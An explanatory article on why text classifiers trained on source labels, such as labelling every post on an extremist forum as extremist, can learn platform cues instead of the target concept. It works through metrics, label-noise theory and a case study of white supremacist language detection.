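# Platform cues in text classifiers trained on source labels, and how to test for them

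## What is a classifier trained on source labels, and why do people build one?

A source label assigns a text to a category based on where the text comes from. If someone labels a forum extremist, for example, every post in it counts as extremist, even posts about unrelated topics such as graphics cards. Researchers use source labels to train text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, in work on extremism, news, satire and mental health. The labels take almost no work to produce, and classifiers trained on them often get very high scores. A high score can mean that the classifier detects extremism, but it can also mean that the classifier recognises the forum.

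### Text classifiers and their scores

A text classifier takes a text and returns one class from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. In the usual method, described in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), people label a set of documents by hand, and a learning algorithm uses this training set to learn a function from documents to classes.

Their smallest example has five snippets of film reviews. Three are negative ("just plain boring", "entirely predictable and lacks energy", "no surprises and very few laughs") and two are positive ("very powerful", "the most fun film of the summer"). The new text is "predictable with no fun". An algorithm called naive Bayes takes each class's share of the training snippets and multiplies it by the frequency, within that class, of each word in the new text. It adds one to every count, so that a missing word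 does not turn the whole product into zero, and it skips "with", which none of the snippets contain. The negative snippets have 14 words, the positive ones have 9, and the vocabulary has 20 different words. "Predictable" therefore gets (1 + 1)/(14 + 20) = 2/34 for the negative class and (0 + 1)/(9 + 20) = 1/29 for the positive class. "No" gets the same two values, and "fun" gets 1/34 and 2/29. The products are:

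- negative: 3/5 × (2 × 2 × 1)/34³ ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁵
- positive: 2/5 × (1 × 1 × 2)/29³ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵

The negative class comes out nearly twice as likely as the positive one. The calculation uses only word counts, so it treats a word as evidence even if the word has nothing to do with the film's quality. "Summer" is now evidence for a positive review because it happened to occur in one.

Most current classifiers start from a neural network, such as BERT, that has already been trained on a large amount of general text and is then trained further on the labelled examples. These networks take word order and context into account, but they can still learn to use any feature that separates the classes in the examples, even a word like "summer".

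To measure a classifier's performance, its builders hold back some of the labelled texts, called the held-out or test set, and compare the classifier's answers with the labels. For example, a test set might have six posts, two of them extremist. The classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1 and classifies it as extremist if the score is above 0.5.

| Post | Label | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
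| A | extremist | 0.9 | extremist |
| B | extremist | 0.4 | neutral |
| C | neutral | 0.6 | extremist |
| D | neutral | 0.3 | neutral |
| E | neutral | 0.2 | neutral |
| F | neutral | 0.1 | neutral |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here 4 out of 6, or 0.67. It can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 90 posts in 100 are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 0.9.

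Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on positive texts and the accuracy on negative texts. For the table, that gives (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 0.625. The program that always answers "neutral" drops to 0.5. The worked example for *balanced_accuracy_score* in the Python library scikit-learn has the same pattern of hits and misses as the table, and also gives 0.625.

ROC AUC depends only on how the posts are ranked, not on the 0.5 cut-off. Google's *Classification*, a lesson for programmers, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Two extremist and four neutral posts make eight pairs of one extremist and one neutral post. Seven pairs are in the right order and one is not, because B ranks below the neutral post C, so the ROC AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking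 gives 1. Some papers multiply these values by 100.

Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive (here 1 of 2), and recall is the share of positive texts that the classifier flags (also 1 of 2), so F1 is 0.5.

All these measures assume the labels are correct. In a textbook exercise, a person assigns manual labels by reading the posts and applying a written definition.

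### Source labels as a kind of weak supervision

Weak supervision means training on easily obtained, imperfect labels that come from rules or outside knowledge. *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification* (2020) defines a rule as a mapping f → C, which gives the label C to every document with the feature f. A document that matches no rule stays unlabelled. A sample rule in *Cheap Learning* (2024), a paper on training language models with very little data, marks a text as negative if its sentiment score is below −0.25 and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. The feature can be almost anything a program can look up, such as a keyword, the length of the text, the output of another model, or the text's source.

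Source labels come from a rule about where a text comes from. The feature f is "this text comes from domain d", where a domain is a platform, forum, news outlet or website, and C is the class the researchers gave that domain. Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues (2020) call this practice distant supervision, another common name for it, in *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection*, and warn that it inevitably adds noise.

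Most weak supervision uses several overlapping rules, and a statistical model compares their outputs to estimate the best label for each text. Source labeling usually relies on a single rule that labels every text. There is then no second rule to compare it with, so you can't estimate from the labels alone how often they are wrong.

### The recipe

The target concept is what the classifier should detect in a text, such as white supremacist ideology or satire. The recipe for a classifier has four steps:

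1. List domains known for the target concept.
2. List neutral domains.
3. Copy each domain's label to all of its texts.
4. Train and test on a random split, a division into training and test texts in which the same domains appear on both sides.

Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, built a dataset of 144,000 posts in much this way. The positive posts came from nine subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), including r/depression, r/ADHD and r/schizophrenia, and the control posts came from six, including r/sports, r/travel and r/politics. The researchers also looked for posts in which users disclosed a condition, and removed users who had posted in both groups. They used 120,000 posts from ten of the subreddits for training, validation and testing, and set aside 24,000 posts from the other five as an external check. This external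 check is a source-disjoint split, meaning that no source appears in both the training and the test data, whereas many studies test only on a random split.

Researchers in several fields label texts by their source. For extremism, *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (Yoder, Diab and colleagues, 2023) pairs posts from sites such as the forum Stormfront with texts from neutral and anti-racist sources. For news reliability, *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) compares established newspapers with five outlets identified as propaganda by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, and VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign interference. For partisanship, *DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019) labels 103,812 Dutch news articles by the newspaper that printed them. For satire, the TSHP-17 corpus, which Da San Martino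 and colleagues describe, labels articles as trusted, satire, hoax or propaganda by the class of their outlet. For mental health, *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (Sekaran, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the subreddit of each of 54,412 posts as the label for the writer's condition.

Sekaran and colleagues call these labels ground truth, although one of their five "conditions" is Off My Chest, which is not a disorder. Their paper dates from November 2026, so the practice is current. Ready-made datasets help it continue. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), a study of language models, uses a public collection of about 200,000 Reddit posts whose label records only whether a post came from a depression-related subreddit.

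The first two steps of the recipe require human judgement. Sometimes the forum's name is enough to determine the label, as with r/bipolar, and sometimes a rating organisation has already rated the sources. Yeh and colleagues had no such ratings for Dutch newspapers, so they asked 3,610 subscribers to place their own politics on a scale from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right), and averaged the answers for each newspaper. They treated three newspapers, with averages between −0.64 and −0.43, as partisan and the other eight as non-partisan. They acknowledge that this division is not very reliable, but all 103,812 labels depend on it.

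### Why not just read the texts?

Yeh and colleagues argue for source labels because reading each article takes a lot of work, whereas a publisher's label covers all of its articles. They accept that partisan papers print some non-partisan articles and that non-partisan papers print some partisan ones, but they expect the labels to carry more information than noise. They also had 3,926 newspaper subscribers rate 1,536 articles over about two months. After the researchers dropped unreliable raters and articles with too few ratings, 766 articles were left. Labeling by publisher produced more than 100 times as many labeled articles.

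Expert readers cost even more. For *IYKYK*, a study of coded language on two extremist forums, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) employed doctoral researchers in sociology at $37 an hour. At that wage and one minute per post, reading Hasan and Saquer's 144,000 posts once would take 2,400 hours and cost $88,800. That excludes the cost of checking the first reader against a second.

One minute may also be optimistic. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched a language model's training data for extremist documents. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, closely read 30 of the texts they found, some four pages long, three times on different days. Four remained undecided because the context was missing.

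One cause of the difficulty is that extremist groups develop a vocabulary that outsiders misread. On the incel forum that de Kock and colleagues examined, "going ER" refers to the mass murderer Elliot Rodger, not to a hospital. Knowing the vocabulary is not enough, because the groups also use it to chat about harmless things. Short posts also give a reader very little context. Yoder and colleagues report that the annotators of one set of tweets reached an agreement of only 0.11 on whether a tweet was white supremacist, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

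Experts also disagree about what extremism is. Nikolaev and Mattheis gave the same language model three published definitions and the same 200,000 documents. It flagged 301 documents under the extremism scholar J. M. Berger's definition and 195 under the British government's. A builder who uses source labels can avoid this dispute, or at least shift it to a few dozen domains, and most people will agree that Stormfront is extremist.

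Source labels also provide a lot of data, because every text on a listed domain becomes an example. Yoder and colleagues had 4.3 million posts before any filtering.

A language model can now apply a written definition to every text, which makes it a serious alternative to source labels. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of the harm that the QAnon conspiracy movement does to relationships, used a language model to label emotions because manual annotation for a custom classifier would have cost too much. The model's labels reached an average kappa of 0.6 with two human readers on 100 posts, which is decent but well short of perfect agreement. The results of Nikolaev and Mattheis give more reason for caution. Mattheis read 30 texts that one language model had flagged as extremist and a second had confirmed, and judged only ten to be extremist. Six more were hate speech without an extremist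 narrative, and several of the rest were news reports. Labels from a language model therefore also need checking by a reader, but unlike source labels, they depend on what the text says.

### Two things a classifier could learn

In a hypothetical example, a team wants to detect white supremacist ideology. It downloads posts from Rampart, a white supremacist forum, and Plaza, a general discussion site. It labels every Rampart post "supremacist" and every Plaza post "neutral", shuffles the posts and trains a classifier on a random split. But some Rampart posts are about repairing laptops, and a few Plaza posts are openly supremacist. The contamination rate α is the share of source-positive texts (here, Rampart posts) that lack the concept, and the contamination rate β is the share of source-negative texts (Plaza posts) that express it.

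The classifier may have learned to detect the ideology, or it may have learned to detect Rampart itself from the members' greetings, the moderators' names, or the way the forum's software lays out a quotation. Such features are platform cues, which reveal the domain of a text but are not part of the target concept. If most Rampart posts are ideological and hardly any Plaza posts are, a classifier that detects the ideology and one that detects the forum will give nearly every post the same label. They would label the laptop thread differently. A matched-domain test uses such cases. People read posts from Rampart alone, label each one by a written definition, and check whether the classifier can separate the supremacist posts from the others. Every real dataset of this type raises the same question of what a model has learned when it reproduces source labels.

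## Why does accuracy on held-out source labels overstate performance?

Source labels are wrong for every laptop thread on Rampart and every supremacist post on Plaza. Held-out posts get their labels from the same rule as the training posts, so they contain the same errors. When a classifier that has learned to recognise Rampart calls a laptop thread there supremacist, the test counts that answer as correct, which makes the score too high. A good classifier would look worse than it is on the same test, because some of its correct answers would be counted as mistakes.

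Testing on held-out posts guards against memorisation, but not against an error shared by the training and held-out labels. Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, calls this circular evaluation. In that study, models assigned fine-grained subjects to scientific records, using labels from an archive's own indexing process. They reached an F1 of about 0.54 on those labels but about 0.03 on independently verified ones. The archive's labels were not source labels, but the circularity is the same. Yoder and colleagues warn of this problem in classifying white supremacist language, where a classifier may learn what distinguishes 4chan from Reddit.

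### Two models and 20,000 posts

Suppose the team collects 10,000 posts from each site. On Rampart, 4,000 posts (40%) express white supremacist ideology, and on Plaza 100 posts (1%) do. The contamination rates are therefore α = 0.6 and β = 0.01, but the team doesn't know these rates because nobody has read the posts. It compares two classifiers. Model A recognises the platform 98% of the time and ignores what a post is about. Model B detects the ideology perfectly.

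| | Rampart | Plaza |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts that express the ideology | 4,000 | 100 |
| Source label of every post | supremacist | neutral |
| Posts that Model A flags | 9,800 | 200 |
| Posts that Model B flags | 4,000 | 100 |

Model A matches the source label on 9,800 of the 10,000 posts from each site, so it scores 98%. Model B matches it on the 4,000 Rampart posts that it flags and the 9,900 Plaza posts that it does not flag, which is 13,900 posts out of 20,000, or 69.5%. Its other 6,100 answers count as errors, although all of them are correct. A team that chooses by held-out score will choose Model A.

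Scoring the models against labels based on reading the posts would reverse their ranking. Because Model A ignores content, it flags 98% of the supremacist posts on Rampart (3,920) and 98% of the other posts there (5,880). On Plaza it flags 2 of the 100 supremacist posts and 198 of the other posts. Only 3,922 of its 10,000 flags are correct, a precision of 39.2%. It also correctly leaves 9,822 non-supremacist posts unflagged, so its accuracy at identifying supremacist posts is 13,744 out of 20,000, or 68.7%, compared with 79.5% for a program that always answers "neutral".

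Model A's ROC AUC is 0.79 across the two sites combined, but 0.5 within each site, which is no better than random guessing. A moderator using Model A on Plaza would find two of the 100 supremacist posts and flag 198 harmless ones.

Real classifiers are rarely as one-sided as Model A, but some score no better than a program given only the source. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, pooled 5,814 CT scans of mouse skulls from 23 studies and trained a neural network to tell mutant mice from controls. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.872 on held-out scans. A classifier given only the study each scan came from reached 0.874.

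The network's errors suggest that it recognised the studies, although equal scores don't prove this. It classified 68% of the control mice as mutants if their study had also contributed mutants, but only 4% if they came from collections without any mutants. Its ROC AUC was 0.927 on the whole test set and 0.729 on the nine studies with both mutants and controls. The labels in this dataset are correct, since the researchers in each study knew which of their mice were mutants. The score on the whole test set is still misleading, because study and label go together in the test scans as they do in the training scans.

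The ranking of classifiers can change greatly when they are tested on manual labels instead of source labels. In *SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019), 42 teams built classifiers for hyperpartisan news, meaning articles that take an extreme left-wing or right-wing standpoint. One test set had the publisher's label on each article, and another had labels that people assigned article by article. For the 28 teams with scores on both, the rank correlation is 0.04, calculated from the published results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The team that came first on publisher labels, with an accuracy of 0.706, came 27th on the manual labels, with 0.656. The winner on the manual labels came eighth on publisher labels.

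This comparison is less clean than the example because the published scores are each team's best run on each test set, which may be different runs, and because most teams concentrated on the manual labels. Still, a team with only the publisher labels would have learned almost nothing about which system was best at the actual task.

### What the score would measure if platforms left no trace

Wrong labels alone do much less harm, and we can calculate how much if we assume that a text depends on its domain only through the concept. Supremacist posts then read the same on Rampart as on Plaza, and so do other posts, such as laptop threads. The sites differ only in their proportions, with supremacist posts making up 40% of Rampart and 1% of Plaza. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) studies contaminated data of this kind, and *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability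 Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) works out how the contamination affects a classifier's scores.

The miss rate m is the share of supremacist posts that the classifier fails to flag, and the false alarm rate f is the share of other posts that it flags. Balanced error is their average, (m + f)/2, which equals 1 minus balanced accuracy.

According to the source labels, the classifier should flag every Rampart post. A share 1 − α of those posts are supremacist, and it misses a fraction m of them. The remaining share α are not supremacist, and it leaves a fraction 1 − f of them unflagged. The source labels count both groups as misses:

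miss rate on source labels = (1 − α) × m + α × (1 − f)

On Plaza it should flag nothing. It flags a fraction 1 − m of the share β that is supremacist, and a fraction f of the rest:

false alarm rate on source labels = β × (1 − m) + (1 − β) × f

Adding the two lines and dividing by 2 gives the formula:

balanced error on source labels = (1 − α − β) × balanced error on the concept + (α + β)/2

In the example, 1 − α − β is 0.39 and (α + β)/2 is 0.305. Model B has no errors on the concept, so its balanced error on the source labels is 0.305, which agrees with the count above. No classifier can have a balanced error below zero on the concept, so under the assumption no classifier can exceed a balanced accuracy of 1 − (α + β)/2 on the source labels. Here that ceiling is 69.5%. (Plain accuracy on the source labels is the same number, because the two sites contribute equally many posts.)

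The formula also shows that source labels rank detectors correctly if the detectors don't use platform cues and α + β is less than 1. A detector that misses 10% of the supremacist posts and flags 10% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 90% on the concept and 65.6% on the source labels. For a detector that makes each mistake 20% of the time, the figures are 80% and 61.7%. The better detector still scores higher on the source labels, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.9. A team could therefore train on such labels and keep the model with the highest balanced accuracy without knowing α or β.

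ROC AUC follows the same formula, so a perfect detector would have an AUC of 0.695 on the source labels. If one post is drawn at random from each site, neither post is supremacist in 59.4% of pairs, and even a perfect detector can then only guess which one came from Rampart. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error and AUC are essentially the only measures that can be optimized on contaminated labels without knowing anything about the contamination. Finding the best cut-off for F1 or plain accuracy generally requires some of that knowledge.

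### How a recognisable platform breaks the formula

The assumption is almost never true of text. Kouw and Loog (2019) point out in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* that authors write differently on different platforms, and that the language of online film reviews differs from that of tweets. Platform cues like these can distinguish laptop threads on Rampart from those on Plaza.

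Model A's balanced error on the source labels is 0.02. Solving the formula for its error on the concept gives (0.02 − 0.305)/0.39, or about −0.73. An error rate cannot be negative, so the assumption must be false, and something in the posts other than the ideology must reveal the platform. The same is true for any score that exceeds the ceiling by more than sampling error. The ceiling is therefore a useful check for platform cues once someone has estimated α and β by reading a sample.

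This check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. A classifier that ignores the ideology and recognises the platform 65.6% of the time gets the same source-label score as the detector above with 90% balanced accuracy. A score below the ceiling can therefore come from either a good detector or a useless one.

Research on label noise, or wrong labels, distinguishes errors that depend only on a post's class from errors that also depend on its text, and this distinction explains the difference. If nothing in a post reveals its platform, the probability that its label is wrong depends only on its class. Of the 15,900 posts without the ideology, 6,000 are on Rampart, so such a post has a 37.7% chance of a wrong label, whatever else it says. For a supremacist post, the chance is 100 in 4,100, or 2.4%. If posts also contain a platform cue, such as the way Rampart's software lays out a quotation,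 a laptop thread with that layout always has the wrong label, while the same thread in Plaza's layout always has the right one. The errors then follow a pattern in the text, which a classifier can learn as easily as any other pattern.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analysed noise that depends on the text. Let η be the probability that a given text expresses the concept. Let ρ₁ be the probability that its label is wrong if it does, and ρ₀ the probability that its label is wrong if it does not. Then:

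probability of a positive label = (1 − ρ₁) × η + ρ₀ × (1 − η)

For a text in Rampart's layout, ρ₁ is 0 and ρ₀ is 1, because every post there has a positive label. The right-hand side becomes η + (1 − η), which is 1. For a text in Plaza's layout the values are reversed, and the result is 0. Neither result depends on η, so the label contains no information about the concept. The 2016 paper assumes that ρ₁ + ρ₀ is below 1 for every text, and remarks that at exactly 1 the label would be independent of η. This assumption excludes source labels on a fully recognisable platform, because the sum there is exactly 1.

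The paper's guarantees require milder noise than source labels have. If each text's label is wrong less than half the time, and equally often whether or not the text has the concept, then the classifier with the best plain accuracy on the noisy labels is also the best on the true ones. This guarantee doesn't extend to balanced accuracy, because the right cut-off varies from text to text under this kind of noise. The ranking of texts is still correct, and AUC still reliable, if the errors are concentrated in the hard cases, as they tend to be when people label texts. Source labels don't have that pattern either. For example, a thread about laptop repair on Rampart is easy to judge, but its label is always wrong.

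Platform cues also undermine a method for correcting the score by statistics alone. Menon and colleagues (2015) estimate α and β from a classifier's own probabilities. Without platform cues, the best possible classifier in the example would give a harmless post a 37.7% chance of coming from Rampart and a supremacist post a 97.6% chance. From these lowest and highest probabilities, the method recovers α = 0.6 and β = 0.01. Model A is much surer of the platform. If it gives every post a probability of either 2% or 98%, the method returns 0.02 for both α and β. The labels therefore appear cleaner as the classifier gets better at recognising the platform.

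### Why more data and a stronger model do not help

If the wrong labels are unrelated to the rest of the text, more data does help. The training set then has thousands of harmless posts with each label, nothing in the text predicts which label a post got, and the errors average out. Menon and colleagues tested this in 2015 by flipping training labels at random in several standard datasets. When they flipped 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones in a dataset of spam emails, balanced error on a clean test set rose only from 6.9% to 10.5%. In their theory, the noise makes the bound on the remaining error 1/(1 − α − β) times larger, which is 2.6 times in the example, but the bound still shrinks as the classifier gets better at predicting the noisy labels.

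A larger dataset doesn't remove platform cues, because it only adds more laptop threads in Rampart's layout, all labelled "supremacist". The classifier with the lowest possible error on the source labels recognises platforms perfectly, and more training brings a model closer to that classifier. Choosing a model's settings by the held-out score also favours models that recognise platforms.

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich et al., 2022) compared the effects of random label errors and errors from keyword rules on classifiers built from the BERT network. In one experiment, replacing 70% of the training labels on English news articles in four categories with random wrong ones reduced accuracy on a clean test set from 94.4% to 85.5%. Another experiment used news headlines in Hausa, a West African language, labeled by keyword rules. For example, a rule for the topic "Africa" looks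 for the names of African countries and their capitals. These rules got about half of the training labels wrong, a smaller share than in the English experiment, but accuracy fell further, from 83.6% to 47.0%.

The Hausa dataset has only 2,045 training headlines, but the same headlines with correct labels were enough to reach 83.6%, so size can't explain the fall. With random noise, the wrongly labelled examples stood out by their high loss, a measure of how badly the classifier's prediction fits a training example's label. With the keyword rules they stood out much less, because the network was learning the wrong labels about as readily as the right ones. A keyword rule is a pattern in the text, and so is a forum's quotation layout. Four methods for handling noisy labels made little difference. One of them was given the true error rates for each class and still reached only 46.6% on the Hausa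 headlines.

A stronger model may even be worse, because it is better at finding patterns in the label errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten well-known test sets. They then scored 34 existing models on only the mislabelled images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for which human reviewers had agreed on a better label.

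The large network NASNet ranked first on the original, wrong labels and the much smaller ResNet-18 ranked last, but on the corrected labels ResNet-18 ranked first and NASNet 29th. None of the models had trained on these images, so they can't have memorised the mistakes. The larger models had learned the systematic part of the labelling errors from other images. Northcutt and colleagues leave open exactly how this happens, and their evidence comes from photographs, but it fits the Hausa result. It also matters for the usual way of choosing a model, because a team that swaps a small network for a large one and sees the source-label score rise can't tell whether the new network is better at detecting the ideology or the forum.

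### When the score is still informative

A low score on the source labels is more informative than a high one about how well a classifier detects the ideology. Suppose a classifier scores 50% on the source labels because it flags the same share of posts on both sites. Supremacist posts make up 40% of Rampart and 1% of Plaza, so a single flagging rate can't fit both sites. The classifier's accuracy at detecting supremacist posts therefore can't exceed 80.5%, one point more than a program that always answers "neutral". If a classifier can't separate the sites at all, we know without reading any posts that it won't detect the ideology well.

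A high score on source labels is closer to accuracy on the concept when the contamination rates are small. If 98% of Rampart's posts and 2% of Plaza's were supremacist, Model A would still score 98% on the source labels, and its accuracy on the concept would be 96.1%. That gap of about two points applies only to posts drawn in equal numbers from these two sites. Within each site, Model A would still do no better than guessing, and on a third site its answers would depend on whether the posts happened to look more like Rampart's or like Plaza's. Kouw and Loog point out in their review that every method for moving a classifier to a new domain without labels from that domain assumes something about how the domains are related, and that every such classifier fails in some setting.

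Held-out scores with noisy labels can also be good enough for small decisions, such as when to stop training. BERT first learns the general pattern and later begins to memorise individual wrong labels, so the stopping point matters. Zhu and colleagues chose it by accuracy on noisy held-out labels and compared the result with a choice based on clean labels. The difference was often less than half a point at moderate levels of random noise, and one to two points with the keyword rules. But this only chooses between versions of one model, and the best version on the Hausa headlines was still right less than half the time. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking of the 34 ImageNet models, because only 2.9% of the labels used for scoring needed correction. By contrast, 30.5% of the source labels in the example are wrong.

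Very little reading is sometimes enough to get further. Nobody can calculate accuracy, precision, recall or F1 without true labels, so *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) estimates the lowest and highest values consistent with what is known, called Fréchet bounds.

In the example, suppose the team knows α and β and how many posts each model flags on each site, but has no label for any individual post. Model A leaves only 200 Rampart posts unflagged, so it must have flagged at least 3,800 of the 4,000 supremacist ones. On Plaza it may have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 100 supremacist posts. Its accuracy on the concept must therefore lie between 67.5% and 70.5%, well below its score of 98%. Model B's accuracy could be anywhere from 59% to 100%, because the 4,000 posts it flags on Rampart could be exactly the supremacist ones or include none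 of them. These bounds are enough to reject Model A, but to find out that Model B is perfect, someone has to read posts from each site and compare them with its answers.

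## How was the problem handled in detecting white supremacist language?

Researchers on online hate adopted source labels early because it is easier to find hateful forums than to label individual posts. At first they also used those labels for testing. Yoder and colleagues still trained their classifier of white supremacist language mostly on source labels, but they tested it on posts that people had read and labeled.

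### Whole communities as labels

Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017), in *A Web of Hate*, treated every comment in a hateful subreddit as hateful. They chose three subreddits, one hostile to Black people, one to fat people and one to women, and paired the comments from each with an equal number of random comments from elsewhere on Reddit. Classifiers that used only word frequencies separated the two groups with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.81 on held-out comments. The researchers knew that some comments in a hateful subreddit are harmless chatter. They considered labelling a test set by hand but decided against it, partly because people disagree so much about hate speech. In an earlier study, coders of different races had agreed on only 33% of tweets.

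They then read some of the errors for the subreddit hostile to Black people. Most of the comments that the classifier had "missed" were not racist, such as a remark that IP bans are easy to get around. Saleem and colleagues concluded that the classifier was probably better than its score. But this check could not show that the score was too high, because it covered only comments on which the classifier and the source label disagreed. If the classifier flagged harmless chatter in the racist subreddit, the label agreed with it and the comment was not counted as an error.

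Their tests on other sites are more informative. A classifier trained on Reddit comments reached an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.82 on Voat, a Reddit competitor, and 0.77 to 0.82 on separate web forums, so it did not depend on anything peculiar to Reddit. These tests still used source labels, and the Voat communities had the same names as the Reddit ones and probably many of the same members, who would have brought their jargon with them. When the researchers trained on hostility to one group and tested on hostility to another, accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.60, barely above chance, so the classifier had learned how one community talks about its target and little about hatred in general.

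The *Bag of Communities* study, described in a Georgia Tech (2017) news release, came closer to testing the concept. Its researchers trained a model on posts from nine communities, five of them abusive, such as the anonymous message board 4chan, and four supportive, such as the heavily moderated MetaFilter. They then used the model to predict which posts in a separate community were abusive. With no examples from it, the model was right about 75% of the time. After also training on 100,000 human-moderated posts from that community, it was right 91.18% of the time. Moderators' decisions depend on what a post says, though they are not labels based on a written research definition. The 16-point gain suggests how much the model could not learn from the nine outside communities.

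### What Yoder and colleagues collected

Yoder and colleagues gathered 4.3 million posts from nine existing datasets, about three quarters of them from 4chan. Where they could, they selected parts of a platform rather than all of it. From 4chan's politics board, they took posts whose writers had chosen to display a Nazi, Confederate, fascist or white supremacist flag, along with threads on fascist and supremacist subjects. They left out Stormfront's Computer Talk section, which is similar to the laptop threads in the Rampart example.

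Many of the remaining posts still had nothing to do with the ideology, so the researchers filtered them further. They removed posts of ten words or fewer, then sorted the rest into 30 topics with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One author read about 20 posts per topic and scored each as 1 (supremacist), 0 (neutral or undecided) or −1 (not supremacist). Most topics averaged below zero, meaning that more of their posts lacked the ideology than expressed it. The researchers kept only the six highest-scoring topics, which concerned antisemitism, anti-Black racism, European politics and Nazism. Finally, they drew a random sample of 100,000 forum posts so that forums would not swamp the other kinds of text. This left 118,842 posts.

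The other class had two parts, 159,019 neutral texts and 87,807 anti-racist ones. To keep the classifier from learning the difference between, say, a tweet and a news article, the researchers matched both parts to the supremacist corpus by type of text:

| Type of text | White supremacist | Neutral | Anti-racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 4chan, Stormfront, Iron March | r/politics, r/Europe | r/racism, r/BlackLivesMatter, r/StopAntiAsianRacism |
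| Tweets | accounts tied to hate groups | tweets with a similar mix of words, minus the slurs | anti-racist organisations |
| Articles | Daily Stormer, American Renaissance | US news | blog posts on Medium with tags such as "anti-racism" |
| Chat | leaked messages of the group Patriot Front | a general collection from the chat service Discord | none |

The supremacist corpus also includes a few books and manifestos. The researchers matched the texts by year as well, to keep a classifier from using the events of a period as a clue. Where the years did not overlap enough, they matched the amount of text instead.

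They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the result. For comparison, they trained the same network on manual labels alone and on both kinds of labels together. The manual labels came from existing datasets and from the researchers' own reading of the topics. There were only about 11,500 manually labeled posts, so the researchers repeated each one five times.

### Results on posts that people had read

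Three of the test sets contain posts with manual labels:

- Saleh, Alhothali and Moria (2020), in *Detecting White Supremacist Hate Speech using Domain Specific Word Embedding*, labelled 1,999 tweets from white supremacist hashtags and accounts, and 1,100 of them (55%) are positive.
- Diana Rieger's team labelled posts from 4chan, 8chan (a similar board) and the subreddit r/the_Donald. Of the 5,141 posts that Yoder and colleagues used, 366 (7.1%) are positive.
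- Alexandra Siegel's team labelled tweets from around the 2016 US election. Yoder and colleagues used 9,743 of them, with 171 positives (1.8%).

Yoder and colleagues report ROC AUC, here multiplied by 100, because the share of positives varies so much between sets. They first tested on a random 30% of each set, and the models trained on manual labels could learn from the other 70%.

| Training data | Saleh tweets | Rieger posts | Siegel tweets | Mean |
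|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 71.6 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 83.2 |
| All manual labels | 65.3 | 86.1 | 92.9 | 81.4 |
| Both | 70.9 | 90.3 | 96.8 | 86.0 |
| Saleh tweets only (BERT) | 74.0 | 81.2 | 89.7 | 81.6 |
| Siegel's word list and classifier | 60.3 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 61.2 |

Source labels score 1.8 points higher than manual labels on average, but only because of the Saleh tweets. On the other two sets, manual labels average 89.5 and source labels 89.1. Combining the two does clearly better on both sets, averaging 93.6.

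The second comparison measured how well the models transferred to new data. The models with manual labels were trained on two of the sets and scored on the third. Yoder and colleagues also added 1,798 quotes from offline propaganda, collected by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that fights antisemitism. Two of the researchers labelled the quotes and judged 1,655 to be white supremacist.

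| Training data | Saleh tweets | Rieger posts | Siegel tweets | Propaganda quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 71.0 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| Manual labels from other sets | 55.2 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 68.5 |
| Both | 70.0 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Saleh tweets only (BERT) | – | 81.9 | 83.9 | 89.1 |
| Siegel's word list and classifier | 56.3 | 61.9 | – | 57.2 |

In the transfer tests, the model trained on source labels beat the networks trained only on manual labels in six of seven comparisons. The exception was the propaganda quotes, on which the model trained on Saleh and colleagues' tweets scored 89.1. The model trained on all the manual sets saw several times as many posts but scored only 68.5 there. Most of the added posts are negatives, and the Rieger and Siegel sets define white supremacy more narrowly, which may be why adding them lowered the score. The 20-point gap between two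 models trained on manual labels is a reason not to draw general conclusions about manual labels from the table. Another is that the source-labelled corpus was about 30 times larger than the manual one.

The two Twitter sets are the best evidence that the classifier learned more than platform cues. Every post in them is a tweet, so a model that only recognises platforms would score about 50. The classifier trained on source labels scored 71.6 and 90.3. It had seen few supremacist tweets in training, because 100,000 of its 118,842 positive posts came from forums, so some of what it learned on 4chan and Stormfront carries over to a different kind of text. A model that learned only a subject, such as race, could also score above 50 on these sets, so the result does not prove that the classifier detects the ideology.

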